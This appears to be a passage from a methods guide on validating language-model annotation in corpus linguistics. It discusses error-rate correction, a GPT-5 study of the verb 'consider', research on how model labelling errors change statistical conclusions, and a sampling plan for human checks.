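For the same reason, the lines used to measure the error rates must be a random sample of the population the linguist is studying. Sensitivity and specificity depend on how many difficult lines the texts contain. If the linguist in the first example measured specificity on textbook sentences and got 99%, the corrected frequency would be 4.0%, still twice the true frequency. If the test lines were unusually hard and the measured specificity was 95%, the corrected frequency would be slightly below zero.

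Even a random sample may not help much with a rare construction. In 500 random lines, the linguist would find about 10 true cases, and the model would wrongly flag about 15 of the other 490. The 95% interval for specificity would run from about 95% to 98%, and the corrected frequency could be anything from zero to about 3.2%. Counting the 10 cases in the hand-labelled lines, without using the model, would give an interval for the frequency of about 1.1% to 3.6%.

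A better plan is to read all 488 flagged lines, which yields the 194 true cases, and then check 500 random lines from the 9,512 the model rejected. If the linguist finds no missed cases there, the error rate among rejected lines could still be up to 0.6% by the rule of three, or about 57 missed cases. The true frequency is then between about 1.9% and 2.5%. This takes 988 hand labels. Labelling 1,000 random lines instead would give a wider interval, from 1.3% to 3.1%.

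In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, only about one report in a thousand is relevant, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more false positives than there are true cases. The study therefore applies the correction only to reports that an earlier step flagged, where relevant cases are far more common.

### 143,933 labels for *consider*

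*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, by Cameron Morin and Matti Marttinen Larsson, is a good test of these ideas because it used a language model to study a real question about language change. The verb *consider* can express an evaluation, as in "They consider him intelligent", or mean "think about", as in "Please consider all options". The evaluative use has three variants: *consider him intelligent*, *consider him to be intelligent* and *consider him as intelligent*. Morin and Marttinen Larsson wanted to know how the share of each variant had changed in American English since the 1820s.

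The study used 99,406 lines from the Corpus of Historical American English, with 15 words of context on each side of the verb. GPT-5 first separated evaluative uses from the rest, then assigned a variant to each of the 44,527 lines it had judged evaluative. It therefore assigned 143,933 labels in total, two for each evaluative line and one for each of the others. The run took 58.6 hours and cost about $104. The prompts contained many examples and warnings about difficult cases, so the annotation was not strictly zero-shot.

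Before the run, Morin and Marttinen Larsson tested each prompt on three random samples of 100 lines, with a pass mark of 95%. The model scored 98%, 98% and 100% on the first task and 98%, 99% and 99% on the second. After the run, they checked a larger random sample, drawn from every combination of decade and genre in proportion to its size.

| | Labels checked | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
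|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 1,454 | 1,440 | 99.0% | 98.4% to 99.4% |
| Variant | 1,428 | 1,416 | 99.2% | 98.5% to 99.5% |

This is strong evidence that overall accuracy was high. The sample for the first task included lines that the model had rejected, so it measures both how often the model missed evaluative lines and how often it wrongly accepted others. The model found 637 of the 640 evaluative lines and correctly rejected 803 of the other 814. Correcting for these error rates changes the evaluative share of the corpus from 44.8% to 44.2%, which hardly matters.

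At the same error rates, a larger share of the flagged lines would be wrong where the construction is rarer. In a web corpus that Morin and Marttinen Larsson had used earlier, only 11.5% of a 200-line sample was evaluative. There, nearly one in ten lines flagged as evaluative would be wrong, compared with one in 59 in the historical sample.

The two checks gave slightly different error rates. In the first, 11 of the 648 lines that the model had labelled evaluative were not (1.7%). In the second, which covered only lines that had passed the first task, the figure was 9 of 1,428 (0.6%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. This may be because the people checking the variant paid less attention to whether the line belonged in the data. The effect on the results is small either way, but the second accuracy figure may be slightly too high.

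### Could the check have detected a false trend?

Morin and Marttinen Larsson also found that the errors did not cluster in time. The 14 errors in the first task were spread over ten decades, and the 12 in the second over eight. They conclude that errors will have "exceedingly little impact" on the patterns they found.

That is right for the large patterns, but the sample was too small to compare individual decades. Its size was chosen to measure overall accuracy to within one percentage point. For the first task, it contains about 73 lines from each of the 20 decades, of which about 41 are not evaluative. If the model had wrongly accepted 5% of such lines in one decade, a sample of 41 would still contain no errors about one time in eight. The figures for small genres are equally uncertain. The 2.1% error rate for variants in film and television comes from one mistake in 48 lines, and its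 interval runs from 0.4% to 11%.

The sample rules out large differences between long periods. If specificity had fallen from 98% in the first century to 93% in the second, as in the invented example, the sample would have contained roughly 37 false positives instead of the 11 it did contain.

The main findings are changes far too large for errors on this scale to produce. In the 1820s, the variant with *as* was about as common as the one with no linking word, but by the 2010s the *as* variant was marginal outside academic prose. In academic prose, *to be* rose from 2.6% to between 15% and 18%. Errors could account for that rise only if the model had mislabelled more than a tenth of recent academic lines as *to be*, but in the whole second sample it wrongly used that label for only 3 of 1,317 lines. A difference of a point or two between neighbouring decades would be much less secure. Measuring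 accuracy to within three points in every decade would take about 160 lines per decade, or 3,200 in all, which is a realistic amount of work.

### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

The largest study of this question comes from social science rather than linguistics. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, such as identifying the topic of a tweet or the ideology of a party manifesto. A few tasks, such as judging politeness, are close to pragmatics. The researchers had 18 models, up to GPT-4o, label the texts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. Corpus linguists make the same kind of comparison when they study a variant in two periods or genres.

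With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences in the human labels, and in another 4% it found a significant difference in the opposite direction. Averaging the rate of false findings (26%) with the rate of missed or reversed differences (36%) gives an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels, and the test reversed up to 16% of real differences.

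High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one task, some model and prompt combinations had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 but random errors would have. This suggests that the errors were unevenly distributed between the groups, as in the false trend above.

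The 31% is partly due to how Baumann and colleagues define a wrong conclusion. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the two results are almost the same. The risk was highest near the 0.05 threshold. But small differences around the threshold don't explain the reversals, and errors also occurred far from it.

The figure should not be applied directly to a study like the one on *consider*, because GPT-4o is now old and many of the tasks required judgements about ideology or framing, on which the models were often inaccurate. The warning about choosing among results is more widely relevant. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one 94% of the time. Even with only the seven best models, the rate was 70%. A linguist who tries several prompts and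 keeps the one with the most interesting trend could easily publish an error without meaning to.

### A test for replacing a human annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is good enough to take over from a person, which accuracy scores don't settle. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the rest. The model wins against that person if it does at least as well, after an allowance for being cheaper. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

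At least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the tasks, such as rating restaurant reviews or describing skin lesions, were far from linguistic annotation. One task, labelling the relation between two associated words, was closer to semantics. Two models passed on that task although they matched the majority label less than 40% of the time. The human annotators agreed on only a third of their paired labels. A pass therefore means that the model is about as good as the available annotators, who may not be good enough for the study.

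The allowance is also generous, at 20 percentage points for experts, so a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the expert it would replace. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. It often needs only about 100 items, and models passed it in about half of the real cases.

Neither test checks whether a model's errors differ between periods or genres. Baumann and colleagues found that passing Calderon and colleagues' test did not guarantee correct conclusions in a later analysis. The test can help a linguist decide whether to use a model, but the linguist still has to validate the study's comparison.

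### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A linguist doesn't have to choose between a small set of human labels and a large set of imperfect ones. In prediction-powered inference, the human labels measure how far off the model is, and the researcher subtracts that error from the model's result for the whole corpus. In its simplest form,

estimate = model's rate in the unchecked lines + (human rate − model's rate in the checked lines)

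Suppose the linguist in the first example checks 1,000 random lines and finds 20 true cases, while the model flagged 49 of those 1,000 lines. The estimate is 4.9% + (2.0% − 4.9%) = 2.0%. It is unbiased even if the model's labels are badly biased, because the same bias appears in the model's rates for the whole corpus and for the sample, and cancels out.

In this example, the simple form is less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies both model rates by an adjustable weight, usually between 0 and 1. At 0, the model's labels have no influence. With the best weight, 1,000 checked lines from a very large corpus would give the same precision as about 1,600 human labels alone in the first example. For a construction with a frequency of 20% and a model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, they would match about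 6,500. The method therefore saves the most work when the category is common and the model is accurate.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to statistical models, such as a regression of variant on decade and genre. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) developed it for social science. The researcher has to know each text's chance of being selected for human labelling, so they can't just label a few examples chosen for convenience. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for this and similar methods.

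Baumann and colleagues also tested such corrections. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. One correction method brought this down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but it missed many more real differences. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions. But their datasets had at most 10,000 usable items, and many had only a few hundred to a few thousand, so 1,000 human labels covered a large part of the data. Many of their models were also inaccurate. A linguist with 100,000 lines and a model that is 99% accurate would gain much more from the model's labels.

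All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 models and themselves as the three human coders. Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and models and people tended to disagree on the same texts. Where the right label is unclear, a correction can only estimate what the human annotators would have counted. This is a minor concern for a clear category such as *to be* after *consider*, but for metaphor or discourse relations it could matter as much as the model's errors.

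### A validation plan

Suppose a linguist has 20,000 lines from each of three centuries and is studying a construction that makes up about 20% of them. The linguist wants to know whether its share has changed by at least five percentage points.

The linguist first writes the annotation scheme and develops the prompt on lines that the study won't use again. The linguist then fixes the prompt, the settings and a dated version of the model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which Morin and Marttinen Larsson used. It also helps to write down the planned comparison at this point, before any results can influence it.

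A trial on 100 fresh lines from each century shows whether the prompt works at all. If it does, the model labels the full corpus in one run, with the lines in random order. In early trials with batches of 200 lines, Morin and Marttinen Larsson found that GPT-5 became less accurate after about the hundredth line. Such a decline in accuracy can look like language change if the lines are in chronological order.

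After the run, the linguist draws a random sample from each century. If specificity is about 95%, measuring it to within two points requires 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² = 456 non-cases. Since four lines in five are non-cases, the linguist needs 570 lines per century, or 1,710 in total. At ten seconds a line, this is about five hours' work for each annotator, compared with almost 170 hours for the whole corpus. Two people should label the sample independently, without seeing the model's labels, then resolve their differences.

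If sensitivity is also about 95%, the margins of error are as follows.

| Labels used | One century's share | Change between two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, uncorrected | ±0.6 points, but centred on 23% instead of 20% | ±0.8 points, plus an unknown error if specificity or sensitivity changed |
| 570 human labels per century | ±3.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| Both, combined with the best weight | ±1.8 points | ±2.5 points |

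The combined method can comfortably detect a change of five points, but detecting a change of one or two would need a larger sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides a program that calculates how many human labels a study needs. For a construction with a frequency of 2%, checking all the flagged lines in each century and a random sample of the unflagged lines would be better.

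The published results should include a confusion table for each century, showing every category, and one for each genre if the study compares genres. Lines from the same text tend to resemble each other, so the linguist should compute the intervals by resampling whole texts rather than single lines. If the tables reveal a serious fault in the prompt, the linguist should revise it, label the whole corpus again and draw a new validation sample.

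Running a second model on the same lines costs little, and the trend should still be there after the linguist corrects each model's errors. The linguist should also publish the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and both sets of labels, as far as the corpus licence allows. Companies withdraw old models, which can make the annotation impossible to repeat, but other researchers can still use the published labels to repeat the analysis.
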